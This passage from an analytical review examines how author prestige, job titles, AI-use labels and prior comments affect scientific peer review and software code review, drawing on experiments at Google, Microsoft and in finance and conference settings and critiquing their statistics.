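Huber and colleagues planted no errors in the manuscript and do not report how many criticisms reviewers raised, so we can't tell from their table of recommendations why a reviewer recommended minor revision for Smith's version. The reviewer may have noticed fewer faults, noticed as many but left some out, or listed every fault but thought them less serious in a laureate's work.

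The organisation ratings suggest that missed faults are only part of the explanation, since reviewers could hardly read 54 pages without noticing how they were organised. There is also no sign that reviewers hurried through Smith's version. Reviewers in each of the three main arms took about 25 days on average to return a report, although this measures when they finished, not how long they spent reading.

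The reports could narrow the possibilities. They run to about 220,000 words, or roughly 400 each, and Palan announced a follow-up study of their contents in 2023. If reviewers of Smith's version raised the same objections as often as the others did, they must have given them less weight. If they raised fewer, it would still be unclear whether they had missed the faults or kept quiet about them. Because the experiment used only one paper, it can't show whether Smith's name made reviewers worse at telling good work from bad or only more lenient, nor which of the three rejection rates was closest to what the paper deserved. Distinguishing poorer judgment from leniency would also require a second paper of clearly different quality under the same names.

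The size of the shift can still be put on the scale of signal detection theory. With normally distributed impressions of the paper and a fixed threshold for rejection, the change from no name to Smith's name is

z(0.482) − z(0.225) ≈ −0.05 + 0.76 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

The change from no name to Inoua's is about 0.4 in the other direction. (Drawing the line between minor and major revision instead gives 0.9 and 0.6.) On the same scale, the two past presidents' names in the surgeons' trial had an effect of about 0.7. The two experiments, though in different fields, therefore agree more closely on the effect of an eminent name over no name than their raw differences of 26 and 19 points suggest.

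### Ordinary differences in prestige

Most reviewers seldom handle a Nobel laureate's paper. Studies of the ordinary range of authors have produced smaller or less consistent effects.

Pleskac and colleagues studied the annual meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, which received 530 submissions, each a 600-word abstract. They recruited 112 reviewers and showed the authors' names to half of them. At least three reviewers from each half rated every submission on a nine-point scale. According to Boudreau, ratings from reviewers who saw the names rose by about 0.19 standard deviations for each step in the coauthors' average seniority, an effect that largely disappeared when the names were hidden. Reviewers who saw the names also gave Asian first authors scores about 0.17 standard deviations lower. But prestige did not always help. Pleskac and colleagues also report that reviewers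 who saw the names favoured first authors who were doctoral students or research scientists.

Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems. It would be easy to read this as a measure of how much names matter, but most of it reflects disagreement between individual reviewers. Boudreau notes that rankings were about as unstable within each system as between the two, so two groups of reviewers who both worked without names would also have chosen rather different programmes. Agreement was weakest among the better submissions, which is where the decisions lay. (If the top group consisted of the 108 submissions accepted as talks, two unrelated rankings would have overlapped by about 20%.)

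This conference also offers a rare test of whether names help reviewers judge quality. Across all 530 submissions, ratings by people who saw the names predicted eventual publication about as well as ratings by people who did not. Neither kind of rating predicted the quality of the talks, their attendance or the number of audience questions, but this is weak evidence because the comparison covers only submissions that had already scored well.

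At WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin had four people review each of 500 papers, two with the authors' names and two without. According to *The present and future of peer review* (2025), those who saw the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies. Since both groups judged the same papers, better work by famous authors cannot by itself explain this. But Huber and colleagues object that reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see the names bid more for papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups may have differed in more than what they knew. Reviewers showed no clear preference for famous authors when bidding, unlike in the finance experiment.

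Charles Fox and colleagues also ran a large trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*, randomising 1,432 manuscripts. Boudreau reports that hiding names lowered scores on average, most of all for authors from rich countries and countries where people speak English well. These country categories are a broad measure of prestige and don't show whether a reviewer had heard of the author. Bastian accepts that hiding names probably reduced prestige bias in the initial reviews but doubts that the trial shows by how much. All three researchers were editors of the journal, and she could find no analysis plan written in advance. One of the prestige results was significant only when the researchers counted both "rejected, but may resubmit" and an invitation to revise as successes. In the first two years, 53% of the reviewers who were not given names guessed whose work they were reading, which would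 tend to shrink any measured effect if many of them guessed correctly.

The weakest effects come from a survey experiment by Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines each rated one abstract. Scientists in the same discipline read the same text, but the author's affiliation was either a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one elsewhere. On a scale from 4 to 20, the 99% confidence intervals ruled out average differences larger than about 0.3 points, or 0.11 standard deviations. Of 36 comparisons within disciplines, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. In one of those, contrary to a bias towards prestige, political scientists were less willing to put the abstract on a conference programme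 when it came from the more prestigious university. Nielsen and colleagues caution that the ratings had no consequences, that few of the scientists they approached took part, and that bias may be stronger in reviews of full papers.

### Why the laureate's name had such a large effect

Part of the explanation is that the finance study compared researchers much further apart in standing. Smith had more than a thousand times as many citations as Inoua, whereas one step in the conference study is roughly the distance between adjacent academic ranks. If that effect is linear, a team three ranks more senior than another would gain nearly 0.6 standard deviations, which is not far below the gain from showing Smith's name instead of no name. The comparison is rough because the conference figure is based on the spread of scores across many submissions, and the Smith figure on the spread of opinions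 about one paper. Still, it suggests that the two results conflict less than they appear to.

The studies also differ in what a reviewer can infer from the name. Huber and colleagues held the university constant and varied the person, while Nielsen and colleagues did roughly the reverse. A university's reputation covers thousands of researchers, so a reviewer learns little from it about the particular person who wrote an abstract. Many finance researchers already knew Smith's individual record.

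Journal and conference trials also average over many authors whom the reviewers have never heard of. Suppose that a famous name lowers the chance of rejection by 26 points and that one submission in twenty has such an author. If names make no difference to the rest, revealing them lowers the overall rejection rate by only 1.3 points. A trial could miss this effect even though the advantage to those few authors is large. The advantage also may not grow steadily with prestige. In an earlier experiment at the *American Economic Review*, which Boudreau describes, Rebecca Blank randomised about 1,500 manuscripts and saw little difference between named and anonymous review for authors at the top five departments. Authors from universities ranked 6 to 50 seemed to do better when reviewers could see their names, but the estimates for these subgroups were imprecise.

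A name could affect this manuscript's rejection rate unusually strongly because reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly over whether to reject it. A moderate change in their impressions was therefore enough to change many recommendations. The same shift of 0.7 standard deviations would lower the rejection rate of a plainly bad paper from 98% to only about 91%. Reviewers may also rely more on the author's reputation when a paper is unorthodox, in which case the shift would be smaller for a conventional paper. The experiment cannot test this because all 534 reports concern a single manuscript. Its confidence intervals account for variation among reviewers judging that paper under those two names, but not for variation across papers or pairs of authors.

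## Google's trial of code review without author names

At Google, a member of the author's own team reviews most code changes, whereas a manuscript's referee may never have met its author. Google requires three approvals for a change. Another engineer must confirm that the code does what the author claims and is understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase must approve it, and someone with a certification in the programming language, which Google calls "readability", must confirm that it follows the company's style and best practices. One reviewer often gives all three approvals. Authors who own the code and hold the certification need only the first approval from a colleague, so an established engineer faces fewer checks than an intern, regardless of the reviewer's opinion of them. When an author without the certification asks for a readability review, Google picks the reviewer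 at random from a queue, and the two are usually strangers.

For *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021) built a browser extension that removed code authors' names from Google's review tool and from the emails about each change. They mainly wanted to learn the practical effects of anonymous review, which a Facebook executive had reportedly rejected as counterproductive for engineering. They knew of no evidence either way.

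The researchers invited 1,650 engineers in early 2019, and 439 volunteered. They randomly assigned 330 to review without seeing authors' names and 109 to a control group that saw names as usual. For about two weeks, a questionnaire appeared each time a participant approved a change. The responses covered 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers in the group without names and 1,935 reviews by 95 engineers in the control group. Engineers whose changes were under review did not know that their reviewers were taking part.

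The researchers compared reviewing time, participants' opinions of their own reviews, and how often engineers later undid the changes. They could not compare verdicts because the questionnaire followed an approval, and they did not plant errors.

### How often reviewers recognised the author

Even with the name hidden, participants named the author correctly in 77% of ordinary reviews, said they were uncertain in 21% and guessed wrongly in 2%. Most recognised the author from the part of the codebase or the nature of the change, and many had talked to the author about it. In the 526 readability reviews, participants named the author correctly less than 5% of the time.

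Reviewers find it much harder to identify who wrote a paper. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, found that 74% to 90% of reviews at three software conferences came from reviewers who did not correctly guess any author. Code written within a team reveals more about who wrote it, and removing names would also fail to hide the author from a model critic that could recognise their style.

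Across both kinds of Google review, participants knew the author about 69% of the time. If recognising an author has the same effect as seeing the name, the two groups differed in only 31% of reviews, so any effect of names would appear at about a third of its true size. The researchers would then have needed roughly ten times as many reviews to detect it equally reliably. Murphy-Hill and colleagues hypothesise that hiding a name may help even when reviewers can guess it, because it reminds them to judge the work and because a little doubt may be enough to change their behaviour. In their questionnaire, they repeatedly asked reviewers to guess the author, which may have weakened any such benefit.

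Comparing the reviews in which participants recognised the author with those in which they did not would not solve the problem. Relative to ordinary reviews before the trial, reviews took 34% longer when the participant was very certain who the author was, and 16% less time when the participant was uncertain. Uncertain reviewers also wrote fewer and shorter comments. These differences may come from the changes being reviewed rather than from knowing the author. The researchers asked 15 participants who had often been uncertain to explain the differences, and 14 replied. The most common explanation was that changes by unfamiliar authors tended to be simple, and only one participant said that not knowing the author had led to fewer comments. Murphy-Hill and colleagues decided that the two sets of changes were too different to compare.

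### Time and perceived quality

Typical active reviewing time, which includes looking things up in other tools, rose from 3.5 minutes before the trial to 4.4 during it in the anonymous group, and from 4.1 to 4.5 in the control group. After adjusting for the size of the change, the experience of the author and reviewer, and other factors, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.35). This result doesn't quite settle whether anonymity affected reviewing time, because their description of the statistical model mentions the group and the period, but no term for one group's time rising more than the other's. Without such a term, the comparison partly reflects the weeks before the trial, when everybody saw names.

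Reviewers in the anonymous group thought hiding the author's name made no difference to quality in 92% of reviews, improved it in 4% and harmed it in 1%. These opinions are weak evidence. In an eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every programmer looked at the profile pictures on proposed changes, but only 2% reported doing so.

Reviewers in the control group, who saw authors' names, may not have reviewed as they usually do. They knew the study was about hiding names, and after each approval they had to say how knowing the author had affected their review. Among authors who received readability reviews from them, 17% felt the reviewer had treated them more fairly than they expected, compared with 6.5% of those whose reviewers did not see their names. In a later survey of authors whose reviewers had not taken part in the study, the figure was 9.5%, which suggests that the control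 group was the unusual one. If the study made the control group more careful about fairness, any benefit from hiding names would have been harder to find.

### What the rollbacks can show

A rollback undoes an earlier change. At Google, the request usually comes from engineers whose software the change broke. Murphy-Hill and colleagues reasoned that better reviews should lead to fewer rollbacks, so they counted rollbacks in the months after the trial (they give the period as 10 months in one place and about 17 in another). In the anonymous group, the odds of a rollback did not differ significantly between changes reviewed during the trial and those reviewed in the two weeks before it (p = 0.71) or after it (p = 0.46). In the control group, the odds were very slightly higher during the trial than before or after it, with odds ratios of 1.02 and 1.01 (p < 0.001 for both). Murphy-Hill and colleagues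 conclude that the quality of anonymous review is at least as good as that of ordinary review.

The rise in the control group is hard to believe. Its members reviewed 2,351 changes in the two weeks before the trial and 2,169 during it. The standard error of a log odds ratio is smallest when half of all changes end in a rollback, and even then it would be

√(4/2351 + 4/2169) ≈ 0.06

The logarithm of 1.02 is 0.02, only a third of that. With so few changes, a difference this small could not be significant at any plausible rollback rate, so the p-value probably reflects a problem with the model.

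The null result in the anonymous group is more believable but not very informative. Murphy-Hill and colleagues do not say how common rollbacks were. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) reports that Linux developers later explicitly reverted 2.8% of handwritten patches. If the rate at Google was 3%, about 230 of the anonymous group's changes from the two weeks before the trial would have been rolled back, and about 190 from the trial itself. The researchers would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about a quarter in the rollback rate, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

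Suppose that seeing any author's name lowered the share of defects a reviewer catches from 60% to 45%, and that every rollback came from a defect the reviewer had missed. Perfect anonymity would then reduce the share of defects missed from 55% to 40%, and rollbacks by 27%. Because reviewers recognised 69% of authors, rollbacks would fall by only about 8%, far too little for this trial to detect. Seeing names could therefore have made reviewers miss a quarter of the defects they would otherwise have caught, without the trial detecting a difference in rollbacks.

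Rollbacks also miss many defects. *RippleGUItester* (2026) traces bugs in the Firefox browser to the changes that introduced them, and finds that 12.2% of 97,347 changes introduced at least one bug despite code review and testing. Firefox and Linux are different projects, but the gap between 12.2% and 2.8% suggests that developers more often repair a faulty change than undo it. Some rollbacks also have little to do with a reviewer's mistake, since a change can expose a weakness in untested code.

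The trial makes it unlikely that hiding names doubles reviewing time or the number of rollbacks. Google went on to offer anonymous review in its own tool, with animals in place of authors' names, as Murphy-Hill (2022) describes in *Using research to make code review more equitable*. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not examine whether anonymity reduces bias, and they say that doing so would probably take a larger study. Readability reviews would suit such a study because Google assigns them at random and reviewers rarely recognise the author. However, these reviews mainly check style and good practice, so they would provide less evidence on whether reviewers catch functional errors.

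### What participants said about authority

The clearest sign of deference in the trial comes from the participants' own accounts. At the end, the researchers asked the anonymous group what the main benefit of anonymous review had been. Of the 198 who answered, 71 saw none or were not sure, and 65 said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they could not rely on the author's expertise. One wrote that being unsure whether the author was an expert "made me pay more attention to the content". Another admitted being more willing to approve changes by trusted authors "even if I don't fully understand the content of the change".

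Some of those 65 also felt freer to comment without considering whether a remark suited the author's status. Closer reading would affect which problems a reviewer notices, and this freedom would affect which of those the reviewer reports.

These answers do not show how common deference was. Asking people for the main benefit encourages them to name one, and the same group had reported no effect on quality after nearly every individual review. Both results could be true if deference matters only in a minority of reviews, for instance when the author is much more senior or the code is hard to follow. More participants called it unwise to show an author's rank and length of service in an anonymous system than called it worthwhile or essential. Almost half of those who named a drawback of anonymity missed the context that a name provides, such as why the author was making the change or how well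 the author knew the code.

### Reputation in open-source projects

Records of ordinary code review show a large advantage for established developers. Bosu (2015), in *Contemporary Peer Code Review Practices and Associated Benefits*, a dissertation that includes joint work with Jeffrey Carver, analysed about 279,000 review requests from eight open-source projects. For each project, Bosu and Carver built a network of who had commented on whose code, then used six measures of each developer's centrality to separate a small core from the periphery. The core contained 5% to 13% of developers, and Bosu and Carver treated membership as a sign of reputation.

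In all eight projects, core developers received their first feedback sooner than peripheral developers, completed reviews faster and had more of their changes accepted. In Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, the median wait for feedback was 1.7 hours for core developers and 5.2 hours for peripheral developers. Reviews took 25 hours for core developers and 72 for peripheral developers, and the acceptance rates were 86% and 50%. Across all the projects, acceptance rates ranged from 70% to 93% for core developers and from 25% to 70% for peripheral developers. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also concludes that experienced developers usually write the changes that reviewers accept.

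Deference would produce this pattern, but so would better code. Core developers know the project's design and conventions, and they know whom to ask for a review. They also submitted smaller changes (in Qt, a median of 14 lines, against 27 for the other group), which are quicker to read and easier to approve. Bosu and Carver compared the two groups without adjusting for these differences. Their measure of reputation also depends partly on past success, because developers whose changes keep getting rejected are less likely to stay and become central to the network.

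Bosu and Carver looked at four Qt developers who started as newcomers and later joined the core. The four waited a long time for feedback at first, and their waits approached those of other core developers after 10 to 25 requests. But three of them had more than 80% of their first ten changes accepted, before they had much of a reputation. This suggests that reputation brought them faster attention, while the quality of their code accounted for most of the acceptances. Four cases are too few to establish this, particularly as Bosu and Carver selected these developers because they had succeeded.

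The comment counts are also inconclusive. Core developers received significantly fewer comments per change than peripheral developers in four of the eight projects, which could mean that their changes had fewer faults or that reviewers were more lenient. Relative to the typical size of their changes, core developers received more comments in seven of the eight. This is some evidence against reviewers approving their work with little scrutiny, although the number of comments need not grow in proportion to the number of lines.

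Bosu's surveys of developers at Microsoft and in 36 open-source projects provide more direct evidence of deference. Reviewers who doubted a design choice were more likely to trust it if an expert had made it. When short of time, they would approve an expert's change after a quick look. Authors earned this treatment only by consistently submitting good code.

*The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) examined pushback at Google, meaning conflict that seems unnecessary while a reviewer is blocking a change. Butler and colleagues report that the analysis covered more than two million reviews, and that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of high pushback than junior ones after adjustments for length of service and features of the change. Even with this much data, such adjustments cannot fully account for how good the code was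 or how hard the task was. Butler and colleagues avoided this problem at Microsoft by showing the same code under different ranks.

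## Microsoft's test of junior and senior labels on the same code

In October and November 2025, Butler and colleagues had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review the same four short pieces of code. Each piece had an invented author, whose name, picture and job title stayed on screen in a header. Two of the authors were Level 1 engineers, the lowest of the four grades in the study, and two were Principal engineers, the highest. The names and pictures were gender-neutral. One author of each rank, chosen at random, had supposedly used AI, as disclosed in the commit message (the author's note on what a change is for). The website shuffled authors and code separately for each participant, so a consistent difference between the ranks must come from the job title.

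Three of the snippets came from earlier experiments on code review and contained eight planted errors in total. The fourth, a function that finds the winner of a game of tic-tac-toe, had none. Participants could comment on any line and then rated the code and its author, but they did not have to approve or reject the change. Butler and colleagues standardised the ratings and averaged them into a few scores. The score for the code's effectiveness combined quality, readability and security. The score for the author's competence combined coding ability with how competent, skilful and masterful the author seemed.

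### What the senior title changed

Reviewers scored the same code 0.148 standard deviations higher for effectiveness when its author had the Principal title (p = 0.001), and scored the author 0.178 higher for competence (p < 0.001). They also rated junior authors' code lower for quality, readability and security, by 0.18, 0.14 and 0.12, apparently in points on the five-point scale. Their answers on whether they would recommend the author for a job, the closest the study came to measuring a decision, were much the same for both ranks.

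Butler and colleagues did not preregister the study, so nobody else can confirm that they chose the question groupings in advance, as they say they did. The two main results would survive a strict correction for multiple testing, but the security finding (p = 0.026) would not, because such a correction for twelve secondary outcomes requires a p-value of about 0.004. Of the three code ratings, only overall quality meets that threshold.

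The effect is much smaller than in the finance experiment, where the laureate's name and the unknown one produced results about 1.1 standard deviations apart. If reviewers approved half of all changes by junior authors, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations in their impressions would raise that to about 56%. Level 1 and Principal are three grades apart, so the effect per grade is 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations, less than a third of the effect of one step in seniority at the decision-making conference. However, the code's authors in Microsoft's test were invented, and a stranger's title may influence a reviewer less than the reputation of a colleague whose work the reviewer has relied on for years.

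Butler and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior reviewers in how the code author's job title affected them. If reviewers were deferring to their superiors, the title should have affected junior reviewers most. The result fits better with a general belief that Principal engineers write good code than with reluctance to contradict someone of higher rank, although testing whether two groups differ takes far more data than testing the overall effect.

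### Comment counts and planted bugs

The number of comments did not differ significantly between the ranks, but this doesn't show whether the title affected how many bugs reviewers found. Butler and colleagues counted all comments, and neither the paper nor its supplement gives the share of planted bugs that reviewers found. One of the snippets calculates how many small boxes an order needs after the big ones run out, and it wrongly returns an error when there are exactly enough small boxes. A comment pointing out this bug would add one to the count, as would a comment asking for a clearer variable name. Reviewers could therefore have found fewer bugs under the Principal title but made more comments about style, leaving the total similar.

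The way Butler and colleagues collected comments also makes the count less informative. Comments were optional at first, and some participants left none even on code with planted bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment per review for the last 45% of the reviews, so participants had to write something even when they had nothing to say. The junior or senior label made no significant difference under either rule (p = 0.56 when comments were optional and 0.26 when they were required).

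In the open-source records, core developers received fewer comments per change than peripheral ones in half of the projects. Rank made no measurable difference to the number of comments on identical code in Microsoft's test, which is some reason to think that the core developers' changes gave reviewers less to comment on.

The experiment could still test detection much better than the medical trials did, if someone read the comments and matched them to the bugs. With 447 people and eight bugs, reviewers had 3,576 chances to catch a bug, about half of them under each title. If they caught 40% and each catch were independent, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points between the two titles. This estimate is slightly optimistic, as are the similar ones for the medical trials. The tic-tac-toe function would also provide a false alarm rate, though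 from only one piece of correct code. So far, the study shows that authority affects ratings, but whether it affects detection is still unknown.

### Whether reviewers noticed the title

After each review, Butler and colleagues asked participants for the author's level to check whether they had noticed it. Only 48% of the answers matched the title on the screen. With four options, guessing would give about 25%.

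Butler and colleagues concluded that participants had taken the question as asking for their own opinion of the author's level. A developer in the pilot had done this because the literal question seemed too easy. The answers also correlated much more strongly with ratings of the code's quality (0.41) than the assigned title did (0.085). But that correlation would also appear if many participants had overlooked the title and inferred a level from the code. The question's wording may have made the title easier to overlook, since it told participants to look at the commit message and the title was in the header.

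The estimated effect of the title on people who noticed it depends on how many did. If everyone noticed it, the title raised their perception of competence by 0.18 standard deviations. At the other extreme, suppose that everyone who noticed the title answered correctly and the rest guessed evenly among the four options. Then only about 31% noticed it, and the effect on them must have been nearly 0.6 standard deviations to produce an average of 0.18. The experiment may well understate how much a title matters to a reviewer who has read it, though Butler and colleagues' interpretation is plausible.

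The question could also have inflated the result. It came first in the questionnaire, directly before the ratings, so it drew attention to rank just as participants were about to rate the code. They would have written most of their comments by then, which may partly explain why the title affected ratings but had no measurable effect on comments.

### An eye-tracking experiment with students

Butler and colleagues contrast their result with *Exploring the Effects of Urgency and Reputation in Code Review* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2024), an eye-tracking study of students. By their summary, the code author's seniority changed how long the students spent on a review but not how they rated the code. *An Eye for Trust* (2026), by the same four researchers, appears to describe the same experiment but gives a different account of the review time. In that paper, 37 students each reviewed six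 patches to a Java charting program. A bug report attributed each patch either to a "Senior Developer" who charged $100 an hour or to a "Developer" who charged $40, and marked it as high or low priority.

The students spent an average of 429 seconds on patches by the senior developer and 420 on patches by the junior one (p = 0.9). Priority did affect the time, as they spent 449 seconds on urgent patches and 406 on the others. They accepted 54% of the senior developer's patches and 57% of the junior's, and their ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

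When the students thought a senior developer had written the patch, they concentrated their gaze more on the methods (named blocks of code) that it affected. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers skim senior developers' code, but the students had little reason to hurry in a laboratory with ten minutes for each patch.

Yabesi and colleagues also scored whether each review was correct, which comes closer to measuring detection than the Microsoft results do. The students were right about 68% of the patches labeled as a senior developer's and 65% of those labeled as a junior's (p = 0.6). With about 111 reviews per label, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points worse under the senior label to 15 points better. That range could easily include an effect large enough to worry a software company.

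Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to rank because they work in a hierarchy, whereas students have little experience of one. Sample size is a simpler explanation for the difference between the two studies. If the senior label had raised the students' ratings by 0.15 standard deviations, as it did at Microsoft, an experiment with 222 reviews would have found a significant difference only about a fifth of the time. The students' ratings were slightly higher under the senior label, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

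### How much of the pushback gap is bias

More broadly, Butler and colleagues wanted to know how much of junior engineers' disadvantage in real reviews comes from their rank and how much from their code. They compared their result with Murphy-Hill and Cheng's Google analysis, in which senior engineers had 62% lower odds of high pushback.

Measuring unnecessary conflict across two million changes requires activity logs, because nobody could ask every developer involved. Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Developers’ Negative Feelings about Code Review*, developed three log-based measures at Google and checked them in a survey that 1,317 developers answered. They flagged a review if reviewers spent more than 48 minutes of active time on it, if the author spent more than 112 minutes getting it through, or if the two sides exchanged at least nine batches of comments. Each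 cutoff marked the top tenth of reviews at the company. The flags caught most of the reviews in which developers felt pushback, but also many in which nobody did. Egelman and colleagues point out that a long review can be useful, for example when a senior engineer is teaching a newcomer.

To compare pushback with ratings, Butler and colleagues treated it as a continuous quantity that counts as "high" above some threshold. A standard formula then converts the odds ratio for a senior engineer against a junior one, 0.38, into standard deviations:

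d = ln(0.38) × √3/π ≈ −0.53

The Principal title raised competence ratings by 0.178. Butler and colleagues divide this by the 0.53 gap at Google to suggest that bias on identical code could account for roughly 33% of that gap. They offer this as an order-of-magnitude estimate because an opinion of someone's competence is different from a prolonged dispute over a change.

The estimated share is unreliable even as an order of magnitude. If the title's effect is estimated as precisely as the AI label's, whose interval extends about 0.095 on each side, the share could be anywhere from 15% to 51%, before allowing for error in the Google figure. The choice of outcome matters more. Using ratings of the code itself would give 28%. The number of comments is the outcome most like the behaviour in Google's logs, and the title had no detectable effect on it, so using comments might give a share close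 to zero.

Butler and colleagues describe the gap at Google as a penalty for junior engineers, and some of it probably is. But if part of what the logs record is useful scrutiny, senior engineers receive less of it, and some of their mistakes may get through as a result. The logs and ratings can't show whether this happens, because nobody counted the errors that remained in the code.

### AI use as author information

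Code-review tools increasingly show whether the author used AI, which could also affect a review. At Microsoft, disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on the competence score, which changed by −0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061). This interval excludes a penalty as large as the one Gai, Hou and Tu found at a Chinese technology company, which would be about −0.28 on the same scale.

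In the Chinese study, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Nearly 98% of the engineers at Microsoft used AI to write code, which may be why they did not penalize others for using it. Only about ten participants never used it to write code, far too few to test whether non-users judged AI users more harshly.

The experiment is less suited to comparing the AI label with the job title. The job title was in the header, and participants had to answer a question about it before they rated anything, whereas the AI label was one sentence in the commit message. Some participants clearly read that sentence, since 28 of 238 written remarks on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But Butler and colleagues did not check how many participants noticed the AI label, which may have had less influence partly because it was easier to miss.

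A label may also affect how people read without changing their ratings. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but two of each participant's files contained passages under a heading that attributed them to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked longer at a passage when it carried this label. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on six lines of fairly complex code, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a 25-line passage. It made little difference on very short passages.

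The participants' eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. Khojah and colleagues take short jumps as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading, and conclude that people spent more time on AI-labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. This conclusion depends heavily on one measure. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra time may have been useful. Some of it may have had little to do with suspicion of AI, since the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the unlabelled version had no prompt. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and several went back and forth to check the code against it.

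Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files to make the task realistic, but did not score whether participants found them. They told participants that nobody would assess their performance, which may have led some to read less carefully than they would at work.

Khojah and colleagues did not vary who the human author was, leaving that for future experiments, but their interviews bear on the question of authority. One game developer said that when a person has written strangely complex code, "there's probably a reason behind it", but that the same complexity in an AI-written function immediately looks suspicious. Status characteristics theory would predict this kind of allowance for a senior author. Some participants also said they reviewed work less thoroughly when it came from colleagues they knew or who were senior to them.

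## Reviews that start from the author's or another reviewer's opinion

A job title gives a reviewer a reason to expect good or bad code, but reviewers often also see someone's opinion of the code itself. Code review tools show each comment to everyone as soon as it is posted, so a second reviewer can read what the first one thought, and the author may have attached notes defending the change. Journals usually collect reports separately, but many conferences let reviewers read one another's reviews and then discuss the paper. Seeing an opinion beforehand could change the verdict, if a second reviewer approves because the first one did. It could also change which faults the reviewer finds, if a comment about one fault draws attention away from the others.

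### One comment about one bug

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing an earlier reviewer's comment affects which bugs people find. Each of 85 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed one of two short Java changes online. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the participants saw a comment from an earlier reviewer pointing out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many people found each of the other two bugs. They expected the comment to help people find the similar bug and to distract them from the different one.

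| Bug left to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1, same kind as in the comment (unchecked null parameter) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1, different kind (wrong result) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Change 2, same kind as in the comment (wrong result in a corner case) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2, different kind (null value elsewhere) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

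Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The bug in that row makes a function crash if it receives null, an empty value. Java developers seldom look for this because they expect the calling code to have checked already. Spadini and colleagues conclude that the comment reminded reviewers of a kind of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

The comment may also have changed what reviewers were willing to report. Some of those who missed the null parameter said that they generally don't check for this and assume the function will receive a valid object. A colleague's comment on one instance told them that it counted as a bug in this code. In signal detection terms, the comment could have lowered their criterion for reporting null bugs without making them better at recognising them. Counting unnecessary complaints about null values would help to separate these explanations,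 but Spadini and colleagues' results do not include false alarms.

The evidence that the comment did no harm is weaker. Reviewers who saw it found the different kind of bug less often in both changes, by 16 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second. The pooled loss is about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 30 to a gain of 9. Spadini and colleagues argue that a much larger sample would have shown only a trivial effect. That is reasonable for the second change, but a true loss of 16 points, as in the first, would be far from trivial. Overall, the comment still did more good than harm. In the first change, reviewers who saw it found an average of 1.3 of the two remaining bugs, compared with 0.9 for the others, and in the second the averages were about equal.

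The participants were not unusually resistant to suggestion. In a separate test, the researchers flashed words containing the letter T on the screen, and about 70% of participants then showed the expected bias towards overestimating how common the letter is. Reviewers were poor judges of how much the comment on the second change had influenced them. Half of those who saw it and found the similar bug said the comment had been extremely influential, although their group did not find that bug significantly more often.

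Every comment in this experiment correctly reported a fault, so a reviewer who read that a colleague had found a null bug learned something useful about the code. Spadini and colleagues did not test wrong comments or comments saying that the change looks fine, either of which might have a very different effect.

### A whole review from ChatGPT

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave reviewers much more to start from. They recruited 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience, and planted 48 faults in small Java or Python programs, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers reviewed the program unaided. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran on GPT-4, now several generations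 old. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was generated automatically.

| | Unaided | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
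| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's review therefore lengthened the list of issues without raising the share of planted faults that reviewers caught. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and those from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Neither kind of automatic review appeared to save time, since people had to read the comments and check them against the code.

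Tufano and colleagues suspect that the automatic review biased the developers. It had already identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers added few more. If people and ChatGPT had caught faults independently of each other, the two together should have caught about 71%:

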